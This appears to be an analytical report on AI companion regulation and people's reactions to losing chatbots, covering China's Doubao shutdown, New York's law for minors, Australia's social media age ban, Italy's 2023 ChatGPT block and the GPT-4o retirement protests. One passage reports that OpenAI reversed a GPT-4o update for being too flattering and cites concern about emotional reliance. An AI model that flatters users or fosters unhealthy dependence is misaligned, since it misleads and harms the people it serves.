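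Companies had 96 days from the publication of the final measures until they took effect, but Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice. Article 20 requires companies to tell users in advance when they end a service but sets no minimum period. Even a month's notice would have helped people save their conversations and say goodbye, at little cost to ByteDance. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also give people ways to mourn and to move their characters elsewhere.

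Doubao users seem to have had better alternatives than drinkers did under Prohibition, because they could legally download another app. But a new companion with no record of the user's last two years of conversation is a much poorer substitute for the old one than one whisky is for another.

### What the reports leave out

There seems to be no representative poll of Chinese opinion on the measures. The closest is a Tencent Research Institute survey in which 98% of respondents said they were willing to try AI companionship. That figure is high enough to raise doubts about who answered, and the question was not about regulation.

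There is also no published count of the people who lost a companion, although *Fortune*'s headline refers to "millions" left bereft when Beijing deleted their boyfriends. The companies, not Beijing, deleted the companions. ByteDance said in 2024 that users had built more than 8 million agents, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users. It has not updated the figure, and some people built several agents.

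The stories come from people who chose to speak, and heartbroken users had the most reason to do so. The coverage may also draw on fewer people than it seems to. Sixth Tone's postgraduate and *Fortune*'s Li Linlin are both 24, share a surname and had a companion for about two years, so they could be the same woman. An entrepreneur who closed a companion app in 2025 told the *Economic Observer* that most users were not deeply attached, and that many opened several characters each day but hardly said a word to them. That app mainly served people outside China, but the account suggests that the users interviewed may not be typical.

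It is also unknown whether the shutdown made anyone less lonely or less dependent. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 users in mainland China, in which people who were more attached to their companions reported less loneliness and greater wellbeing. The researchers questioned them only once, so the survey can't show whether attachment helped them or whether happier people became attached more easily.

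### Does compliance theory apply to China?

Most of the evidence for Tyler's theory comes from the United States, Australia and Britain, but Chinese users' complaints resemble the ones he would predict. The postgraduate's objection to the blunt shutdown was about respect, and the birth-rate theory reflected distrust of the government's motives. So people in China seem to care about similar things, but that doesn't show that fairer treatment would make them more likely to obey.

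The case can't test that link, because the measures don't forbid adults from using companions. A woman who rebuilds her AI boyfriend on another app is not breaking the law. If the shutdown reduced her sense of duty towards the government, the effect would have to appear elsewhere, such as in her response to an unrelated rule, and nobody has measured it.

Massachusetts voters could repeal their seat-belt law, but Chinese users can't vote out the government that issued the measures. The fact that the measures had not been reversed by November is therefore weak evidence that people had accepted them. Survey answers, such as the strong Chinese support for regulation that Lundgren and Tallberg found, also need caution, because some people may hesitate to criticise government policy to a stranger.

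Deterrence probably explains the companies' behaviour better than legitimacy does. According to Just Security, China often issues broad rules first, and officials and platforms settle the details later through signals and selective enforcement. Regulators can also summon executives, as Shanghai's did in 2025 over the companion app Zhumengdao. A company that can't predict how officials will read a rule has good reason to remove more than the rule requires, whatever its managers think of it.

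ByteDance and Alibaba could help show whether fair, considerate treatment reduces users' resentment. ByteDance gave Doubao's users more notice than Alibaba gave Qwen's, and also gave them three months to save their conversations and suggested a replacement. If this reduced resentment, a smaller share of Doubao's companion users should have complained or deleted the app. The comparison would be rough, since the two apps may attract different people, but the companies should already have the data.

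## Can a ban keep minors away from AI companions?

China's measures let adults keep their AI companions but forbid companies to offer them to minors. American legislators have also focused on minors, and 82% of voters in one poll wanted the law to keep romantic chatbots from under-16s. But the minors who would lose these chatbots were too young to be polled, and many already use AI companions. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

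There is little evidence about what teenagers think of such bans. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study in Bradford, England, notes that in 2024, 72% of British adults supported banning under-16s from having social media accounts. It predicts that adolescents would generally oppose a ban, but bases this on how much they use and enjoy social media.

Parents and children may disagree less than that suggests. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a study by Australia's online safety regulator, asked children aged 10 to 15 and their parents about the right age to have a social media account. The average answer was about 15 among parents and 13.6 among children. So most children seem to accept some age limit, and the disagreement is mainly about 14- and 15-year-olds.

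### What New York's law forbids

New York's new law passed the state Assembly unanimously in June, despite opposition from technology and business groups (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). At the signing in October, Governor Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends (AFP, *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children*, 2026).

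The law lets under-18s use chatbots but requires companies to switch off certain features for them. It applies to almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including ChatGPT. With under-18s, the chatbot may not suggest that it is human, has feelings or has a personal relationship with them. It may not offer personal opinions, ask about their emotions unprompted or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. It also may not use personal information that they gave it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.

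A 15-year-old can therefore still ask a chatbot for help with an essay. If she mentions that her parents are divorcing, the chatbot can respond, but it can't ask her about the divorce the next day.

Under the text the New York State Senate printed in June, the features stay off until a user passes an age check, so companies can't avoid these duties by not asking users' ages. The text exempts customer service bots and workplace systems, as well as research and technical assistants that can't discuss anything else.

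Only the state's attorney general can sue under that text. An earlier version would also have let individuals sue for punitive damages, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing the bill. Companies can't use their terms of service to shift liability to users. If they set up subsidiaries to avoid liability, a court can hold the whole group responsible.

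The wording of New York's ban may lead to over-compliance, as happened in China. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers several of the forbidden categories broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company might decide it is safest to give minors a very dull chatbot or turn them away altogether.

### The GUARD Act

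Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also require every chatbot user in the US, including adults, to have an account and verify their age with more than a typed date of birth.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. The bill had apparently not become law by late October, when Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

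The benefit to a teenager of getting round the rule, *B*, is probably larger under the federal GUARD Act than under New York's law. The GUARD Act would require companion apps to block her. New York's law lets her keep a less friendly chatbot, which may be enough if she mostly wants answers to questions late at night. However, a national rule also leaves her fewer legal American products to switch to.

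### Character.AI's restriction

Character.AI, an American companion company, restricted minors' access before any law required it to. Several families were suing it, including the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters. In late October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and afterwards it offered them interactive stories and other features.

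Nobody seems to have published a count of where those users went. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, or at most about 2 million people. A year later it had about 12 million users in total. Even if every declared minor left, they would account for at most about a quarter of the drop, so the company's decline is weak evidence of the restriction's effect.

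The restriction was also easy to escape because it applied to only one company. A teenager who lost her favourite character could look for a similar one on an app from a rival company that had made no such promise.

### Australia's social media ban

The best evidence on whether age limits work online comes from Australia. Since 10 December 2025, ten social media platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

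The first figures are probably less impressive than they look. Global News (2026) reported that platforms had deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within a month. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, which works out to more than two accounts per child, so many of the accounts were probably spare or abandoned.

eSafety's study, published in July 2026, asked children directly. In the weeks before the ban began, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. In March and April it went back to 1,021 of these families. The results come from the 803 children who were still under 16.

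| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent didn't know the child used social media (among users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parent supported the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

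Headlines focused on the 81.5% figure. A Reuters report, FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026), called these children teenagers, although 336 of the 803 were aged 10 to 12. The figure also doesn't measure how many children evaded the law, because the law restricts accounts and wasn't meant to stop children from watching YouTube without logging in. YouTube was by far the most widely used platform, at 73.6%.

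Account ownership is the better test, and the ban did poorly on that too. About 37% of all the children had an account both before and after the ban began, or roughly seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 13% lost or gave up all their accounts, but most of them still used a restricted platform without one. Only 3% of all the children went from having an account to not using these platforms at all.

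The study has no comparison group of children unaffected by the ban. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the ban's effect may be a little larger than the 10-point drop.

Earlier research by the regulator found a bigger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). Those figures probably come from a survey of 898 parents in January and February, described in *Survey Report*. If so, parents not knowing about every account may partly explain the difference.

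### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the ban began and again about three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

To isolate the ban's effect, Barnes and colleagues used regression discontinuity, comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups are much alike, except that the ban applies only to the younger one, so if it works, social media use should jump at 16. The researchers found no clear jump in daily use or time spent.

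That is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Barnes and colleagues had planned a sample of 450, which they calculated would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use. The study could easily have missed a drop of 10 or 15 points, which a public health official might consider worthwhile. And adolescents about to turn 16 are probably the hardest to keep out, since they look old enough to pass a check.

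Some of the study's other figures are more encouraging for the ban. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the gap between the groups widened by 18 points. Chance, or ordinary differences between the age groups, could explain some of that. Samuel Cornell (2026) stresses in an essay on the study, *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*, how few participants there were on either side of the cutoff.

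A third team, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April for *Why Bans Fail*. They report that 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds. They put compliance at about 27%, which equals the gap between the groups divided by the older group's rate (23.3 ÷ 87.1). This assumes that without the ban the younger teenagers would have used social media as much as the older ones. They probably would have used it somewhat less, so true compliance is probably lower.

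Nobody seems to have published full-year results, because the ban isn't a year old until 10 December 2026. eSafety planned a 12-month survey for November and December, and Barnes and colleagues planned theirs for December. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) still cited the three-month figures and reported that courts would hear challenges to the ban in November.

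### Why so many children kept their accounts

A child may keep an account because the platform never checked her age, because she rejects the rule and gets around it, or because her parents help her. Only the last two reasons relate to the ban's legitimacy. If the platform doesn't check, a teenager who thinks the ban is fair can keep her account without doing anything.

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why they did, and let them choose more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said a platform hadn't yet asked them to verify their age, and 18.2% said a platform's check had got their age wrong. Some 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or above. Parents had helped 10.9% of them get round a check. No other way of getting round the checks accounted for more than 12%.

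The 37.1% are hard to classify. Some of these children presumably changed their age to escape the ban, but others may have lied years earlier to get around the minimum age of 13 that most platforms already had. If a girl claimed to be 13 when she was nine and is now 12, her account lists her as 16, so she did not have to do anything to evade the ban.

The regulator has a motive to blame the platforms, since the alternative is that the law doesn't work. Children may also prefer to say that nobody asked their age than to admit they cheated. But other evidence also suggests that the platforms are at fault. In Barnes and colleagues' study, a third of the under-16s with their own accounts reported no age check, and the most common check only asked users how old they were. In March, eSafety also found that platforms let children retry a check until they passed (JURIST's *Australia online regulator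 reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026)).

It is a little surprising that a possible fine of A$49.5 million didn't produce better checks. One reason may be that "reasonable steps" is a vague standard, and the regulator was still moving from warnings to enforcement when the researchers ran their surveys. ByteDance responded to vague rules by removing far too much, but it had little to lose by removing companions from Doubao. A social media company that removes its young users loses people it hopes to keep for decades, so a vague standard gives it a reason to do as little as it can defend.

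Few parents helped their children break the ban. The 10.9% who had a parent's help are about 39 children, or 5% of the whole sample, although 21% of parents opposed the ban. Most parents who opposed it apparently did not help, perhaps because few children needed help.

That points to a problem with all the evasion rates, which come from a period when staying on a platform usually took no effort. If the checks improve, some children will give up and others will start looking for ways round them. The current figures can't show how many would do each.

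The studies provide almost no direct evidence on legitimacy. eSafety hasn't yet asked children whether they support the ban, though it plans to. Of the children it surveyed, 65.4% said the ban had had no impact on them, 19.9% said its impact was negative and 11.5% said it was positive. Before the ban, 43.8% had expected to be worse off. Because most children reported no impact, it is hard to tell whether they resent the ban.

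### The influence of friends

Bursztyn and colleagues found that most teenagers who ignored the ban said they did so because their friends were still on the platforms and they didn't want to miss out. Teenagers can feel this way without thinking the rule unjust. A girl may believe that everyone her age would be better off without Instagram and still refuse to be the first to leave.

When the researchers asked teenagers how many of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves, the average answer was about three-quarters. In a class of 30, a typical pupil would want 22 or 23 classmates to be off social media first, but at 27% compliance only eight are. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that compliance would hold steady only at about 18%, or five pupils, so they expect it to fall unless enforcement changes. Teenagers also thought that those who complied were less popular,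 which makes others less likely to follow their example.

These thresholds are answers to a hypothetical question, and people are often wrong about what would change their behaviour. But if the thresholds are roughly right, better age checks could lead more teenagers to leave than the checks themselves remove, because teenagers would have less reason to stay once platforms had closed enough of their friends' accounts.

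Attitudes had already moved in that direction. As the table above shows, fewer children thought most people their age used social media. The share who thought children without it were missing out also fell, from 43.3% to 36.3%. Publicity about the ban may explain these shifts better than the ban itself, since children's behaviour changed so little.

Unlike social media, an AI companion is just as good when none of the user's friends has one. A teenager who gives it up doesn't lose touch with her classmates, so one of the main reasons for ignoring Australia's ban doesn't apply. But she also gains nothing when her friends give theirs up, so regulators can't count on a tipping point where teenagers quit because their friends have.

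In other respects a companion ban is harder to enforce. Australia's regulator could concentrate on ten large platforms, but companions are available from many small apps, and a user can run an open-weight model with no company involved. Companion use is also easier to hide than posting on Instagram, which classmates can see. This makes the fall in parents' awareness in Australia worrying. If a boy is talking to a companion about hurting himself, a ban that makes him hide it from his parents could do harm, even if bans make most children safer.

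Legislators might also worry that restricting social media will drive children to AI companions. At three months, eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions, but children used messaging services more, and slightly more of them played online games daily.

### What partial compliance achieves

The Australian government defended the ban after the July study by likening it to minimum drinking-age laws (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). The comparison is fair up to a point, because drinking-age laws do some good even though many teenagers drink before they are allowed to. Ruth Shults and colleagues (2001) reviewed studies of American states that raised their drinking age and found that crashes in the affected age groups fell by a median of 16%.

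However, a shopkeeper can look at the customer, and a teenager has to obtain alcohol each time she wants it, whereas passing one online check may give her access for years. Drinking-age laws also reduce a measurable harm. For social media, eSafety found no change after three months in children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress, though a change was unlikely because most of them had kept their accounts.

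The benefit of partial compliance depends on who complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teenagers use AI companions. Ten talk to them for three hours a day and 90 for ten minutes, for a total of 45 hours a day. A ban persuades half of the light users to stop, but only one of the heavy users. The number of users falls by 46%, but the total time falls by only 10.5 hours, or 23%. If the danger lies mainly in heavy use, nine of the ten teenagers most at risk are still talking to their companions.

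Cornell thinks counting current users is the wrong way to judge Australia's social media ban. He compares it to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act, which bars shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later and is meant to raise a generation that never starts smoking. He argues that delaying access to social media might similarly make it less central to childhood.

eSafety's results slightly support this argument. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure than before to allow what other parents allowed, while parents of older children did not. But the argument also protects the ban from criticism for a decade or more, so its supporters ought to say what they expect to see sooner, such as fewer 11-year-olds opening a first account.

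The case for acting early is stronger for AI companions than for social media, because companions are newer and fewer children rely on them to see what their friends are doing. A ban that applies before a child starts using a companion also spares the child the grief of losing it.

### Age checks and adults

A company can't treat minors differently without finding out which users are adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to the GUARD Act mainly for this reason. It argues that the bill would make everyone hand over identity documents or biometric data to use an ordinary chatbot, and that companies would leak or misuse some of this information. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so linking a passport to those conversations is riskier than linking it to a beer purchase.

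Supporters often reply that adults already show identification to buy alcohol. The EFF responds that a shop assistant glances at a card and hands it back, while a website may keep a copy.

New York's legislators tried to address the privacy objection. The New York State Senate's text requires companies to delete age-check information immediately after using it, unless another law requires them to keep it, and forbids them to use it for anything else. It also lets users avoid showing a company their government identification. An adult who refuses every check can still use the chatbot without the restricted features. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would not let that adult use it at all. Hochul says the law protects privacy because it bars chatbots from retaining sensitive details about a minor's health.

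Accuracy and privacy conflict even if the data is deleted. A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and estimates their ages from photographs. Its check wrongly passes 18 of the minors and wrongly stops 45 of the 900 adults, who then have to prove their age some other way. To halve the number of minors who get through, the company can demand more proof from anyone who looks under 25. That might leave nine minors undetected but stop 180 adults. Any check based on estimates involves this trade-off, so when a regulator demands fewer errors with children, more adults usually have to provide documents.

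The other main objection, made by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, is that broad bans would deprive young people of useful tools. For children's online safety in general, ITIF has proposed letting parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps treat the user as a minor and adults don't have to prove their age. This would protect adults' privacy better than universal age checks, but it would do little for a child whose parents never change the setting.

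Tech:NYC, an industry group, warned that New York's law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, AFP reports. That sounds exaggerated, since the law allows minors to use chatbots for all three. But a general chatbot doesn't get the exemption that a mathematics-only tutor does. A company might reasonably wonder whether a general chatbot that acts as a teacher is claiming "an authority figure role", or whether a pupil's trouble with fractions counts as a personal matter that the chatbot can't remember the next day.

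Supporters consider these drawbacks small compared with the harm the bill is meant to prevent. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill as a way to make AI safer for children by removing features that simulate companionship.

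The argument about deaths is strongest for the bans on encouraging self-harm and secrecy, which hardly anyone opposes, and weaker for the ban on remembering a teenager's bad day. Some teenagers will find it comforting that a companion remembers, as Ruirui did in China, and they have the most reason to get around the age check.

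## How do people respond when they lose an AI model they rely on?

Most Australian children under 16 could stay on social media with little effort, so studies of them can't show much about how people react when a product disappears. Two earlier cases, mostly involving adults, are more useful. In spring 2023, Italians lost ChatGPT after a regulator's order. In August 2025, ChatGPT users around the world lost GPT-4o, a model some of them loved, because OpenAI replaced it with a newer one.

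People who lose a product may object to the loss itself or to the way it happened. A fairer process can remedy only the second objection, so it matters which is stronger.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. According to the lawyers Liguori and Foco, the authority opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative after the breach and months of heavy media coverage.

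The authority gave its reasons in a press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). It said that OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data, and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, and that it did not check users' ages, so children could get unsuitable answers.

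OpenAI cut off all of Italy because ChatGPT can't answer a message without processing it. The authority had not objected to Italians using chatbots, and its order placed no duty on them. A notice told visitors that OpenAI had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy at the request of the Italian Garante", according to ISACA, a professional association. OpenAI had little choice if it meant to obey the order, unlike ByteDance, which removed companions that Chinese law allowed.

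The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, sets out the conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain its use of data to people before they signed up, and let them correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to its use of their data. OpenAI had to ask users their age immediately, but had until 30 September to introduce a system to verify it.

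ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it had met the conditions, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) notes that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. The block was a quick and fairly effective way to change a company's behaviour.

The authority had less success when it later tried to punish OpenAI. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, but a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled on procedural grounds that Italy had no right to judge the company. It did not find OpenAI innocent. The ruling did not concern the emergency order of 2023, which the authority issued when OpenAI had no base in the EU.

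The economist Jeremy Bertomeu complains in an article by his university, WashU in St. Louis, that nobody had asked for the block and that the authority consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. It is fair to object that they had no say, although a regulator responding to a data breach cannot reasonably spend a month on hearings first. But the authority could have sent OpenAI its conditions before the block, with a short deadline, and Italians might never have lost access.

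Bertomeu and three colleagues also estimated the cost to business. During the block, shares in Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares. That gap seems far too large to be explained by losing a four-month-old chatbot for a month, and other news may have affected those firms.

### Two studies of Italian programmers

The best-known figure about the block, that it halved the output of Italian software developers, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which the two economists finished while the block was still in force. They studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and where much of their activity is publicly recorded.

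They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among Italians with the change among Austrians and French people over the same days. Anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. About 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one on a given day. In the first two working days of the block, the Italians' rate fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, which is half of 2.4%. The sample included about 960 Italians in this group, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day.

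Broader measures, such as the amount of code people submitted, did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no effect even on releases, and for the others the effect disappeared after two days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were bypassing the block. On an index from 0 to 100, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

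Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The main differences from the first version are as follows.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Main comparison | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after |
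| Main measures | Releases | Any productive activity, problems resolved, changes accepted by project owners |
| Groups compared | With and without an organisation | Newer and older accounts |
| Overall effect on output | Releases halved for two days among developers with an organisation | No significant effect |
| Getting round the block | More VPN searches and Tor bridge use | The same figures, in an appendix |

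The new version divided developers by account age. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the paper treats as less experienced, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing some productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from about 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. The improvement peaked two days into the block and then shrank.

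Experienced developers normally closed at least one issue, such as a bug report, on about 2% of days, and this share fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The evidence for this drop is weak, because it was significant only at the looser 10% level and not after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. The rise in accepted changes among newer users remained clearly significant after the same correction.

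Beginners may have gained from losing ChatGPT because it was often wrong in 2023 and they couldn't tell. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it gave incorrect answers to 52% of 517 programming questions, and people shown those answers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Account age is a rough measure of experience, since someone who has programmed for twenty years may have opened an account in 2020.

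So the claim that the block halved output does not hold for developers in general. There is still evidence that people looked for ways around the block and that any disruption was brief, but nobody knows how many Italians regained access and how many waited.

These results date from when ChatGPT had few rivals. According to the 2024 paper, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working, but the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were only weeks old. Today, most people who lost one chatbot would legally switch to another, so fewer would probably try to get around a similar block. Models are also much better at programming now, so beginners would be less likely to gain from losing one.

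Italians who used a VPN did not break the order, which applied only to OpenAI. But they kept sending OpenAI their data on the terms the authority had objected to, so the block failed to protect ChatGPT's keenest users. They may still have accepted the authority's right to act, just as a driver who is late for work may look for a way round a closed road without questioning the council's right to close it. Neither paper includes a survey of what Italians thought of the authority.

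### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o left a much fuller record of their opinions. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. The joke was insensitive to people who thought of the model as a friend. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option.

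The dispute continued in September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision when users protested.

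OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a better product, but protecting users was also a reason to prefer it. The company said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and in April 2025 it had already reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The withdrawal of GPT-4o therefore partly resembled China's measures and New York's law, which also target emotional dependence.

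### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first protest using 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half did neither.

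The two groups had lost different things. One person used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another named a companion Rui and felt that the companion was no longer Rui when it ran on a different model. A more capable model might eventually satisfy the first person, but it would not bring Rui back for the second.

Lai then tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to write about rights. A program searched each post for certain phrases and scored it 0 if the writer mentioned no loss of choice, 1 if they implied some disruption, 2 if they said outright that a choice had gone, and 3 if they used words for coercion such as "forced" or "imposed". The program separately recorded whether each post used the language of rights, consent and having a say, and whether it used the language of grief and betrayal.

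Of the posts that complained about lost choice (those that scored at least 1), 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The language of grief was also a little more common in these posts, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Lai connects this to reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to win it back. On that account, users who think OpenAI forced them to change models will argue about their rights, while those who only miss the old model will mostly grieve.

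The evidence for this is weak. Posts that scored 2 were no more likely to mention rights than posts that scored 0 or 1. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 31 posts that scored 3, of which 16 mentioned rights. Accounts averaged about four posts each, so those 31 may come from even fewer people. Judging from Lai's figures, only about 83 posts mentioned a loss of choice, though the program probably missed some because it looked for set phrases.

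The two measures may also partly capture the same complaint in different words. Lai made sure that no phrase counted towards both, but a person who writes that OpenAI forced a change on her partly implies that she should have had a say.

Wu's much larger study, published in August 2026, covers 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, in dozens of languages, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. The full collection, including posts too unclear to classify, came from 6,270 accounts.

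About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights or fair treatment, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons.

People made demands in nearly half of the posts. In 46% of these posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted to get or keep access to the model. They asked for a fairer transition, with proper notice and adequate alternatives, in only 12%, and for compensation or another specific remedy in about 1%.

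These percentages are less precise than they look, because Wu had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, classify the posts and has so far published only preliminary checks of its work. One person reclassified the reasons in 200 posts and mostly agreed with the majority choice of five AI models, though far from always. The classification of demands has not yet been checked this way.

Both studies show only which complaints tended to appear together among people who cared enough to post under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. They can't show that losing a choice caused anyone to protest. They also can't show what most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt, since someone who liked GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

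### Companions that change

In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Users could still talk to their companions, but the companions behaved differently. Lai summarises a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues (2024), who found that users treated the change as equivalent to their companion's death. Users felt grief and betrayal, and argued about whether the company had the right to decide what their relationships could include.

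Removing features instead of banning a product is milder for new users, who don't miss features they never had, but regulators may underestimate how it affects existing users. A teenager in New York who already confides in a chatbot may find that it has stopped asking about her feelings and can't remember what she told it last week. If Replika's users are any guide, she may feel that she has lost the companion even though the app still opens.

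Whether people look for a substitute seems to depend on what they think they have lost. Jaime Banks studied people whose AI companions disappeared when another app, Soulmate, shut down. People who thought of the companion as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on a different service. Others thought it belonged to Soulmate and mourned it as dead.

Lai thinks GPT-4o's users mostly took the second view, which would explain why so few wrote about moving elsewhere and so many tried to change OpenAI's mind. Wu's study also found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. But people who had happily moved to another chatbot would have stopped posting, so the hashtag undercounts them. In China, where the companies showed no sign of giving way, many users did try to rebuild their companions on other apps.

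### The loss or the way it happened?

OpenAI gave almost no warning before the first removal, in August 2025, but about two weeks' notice before the second, in 2026. Posting still peaked around the second removal, which suggests that suddenness was not people's main objection to the first.

The two removals differed in more than the notice given. The second was final, and by then the campaign had been organising and accumulating grievances for six months. Two weeks is also short notice for someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year. The notice may even have encouraged protest, since posting rose quickly once OpenAI announced the date and people still had time to change its mind. But the comparison counts against the idea that a little warning is enough to make people accept a loss.

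The demands in Wu's study seem to suggest the opposite. Posts that demanded only things other than access outnumbered posts that demanded only access by about three to one. But GPT-4o was available for much of the period, so many users had no need to ask for it back and instead complained about how OpenAI was running it. Some of those complaints were also about loss. Users who objected when ChatGPT switched them to another model mid-conversation were losing GPT-4o for that conversation.

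Lai's conclusion that the way a company makes a change can matter as much as the result goes further than the evidence. The scale from 0 to 3 measures how strongly people felt they had lost a choice, not whether OpenAI had consulted them, explained itself or given them notice. Removing a model takes away a choice however the company does it, so even after a long consultation a user could still write that the company had forced her to give up her friend.

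Most likely, people protested mainly because they had lost something they valued, and OpenAI's handling of the loss made them angrier and gave them more to demand. Fair treatment might therefore reduce the accusations of arrogance without reducing the grief. One user posted a farewell to a companion called Hugh and wished there had been a chance to say goodbye. Advance notice would have given the user that chance, but they would still have lost Hugh.

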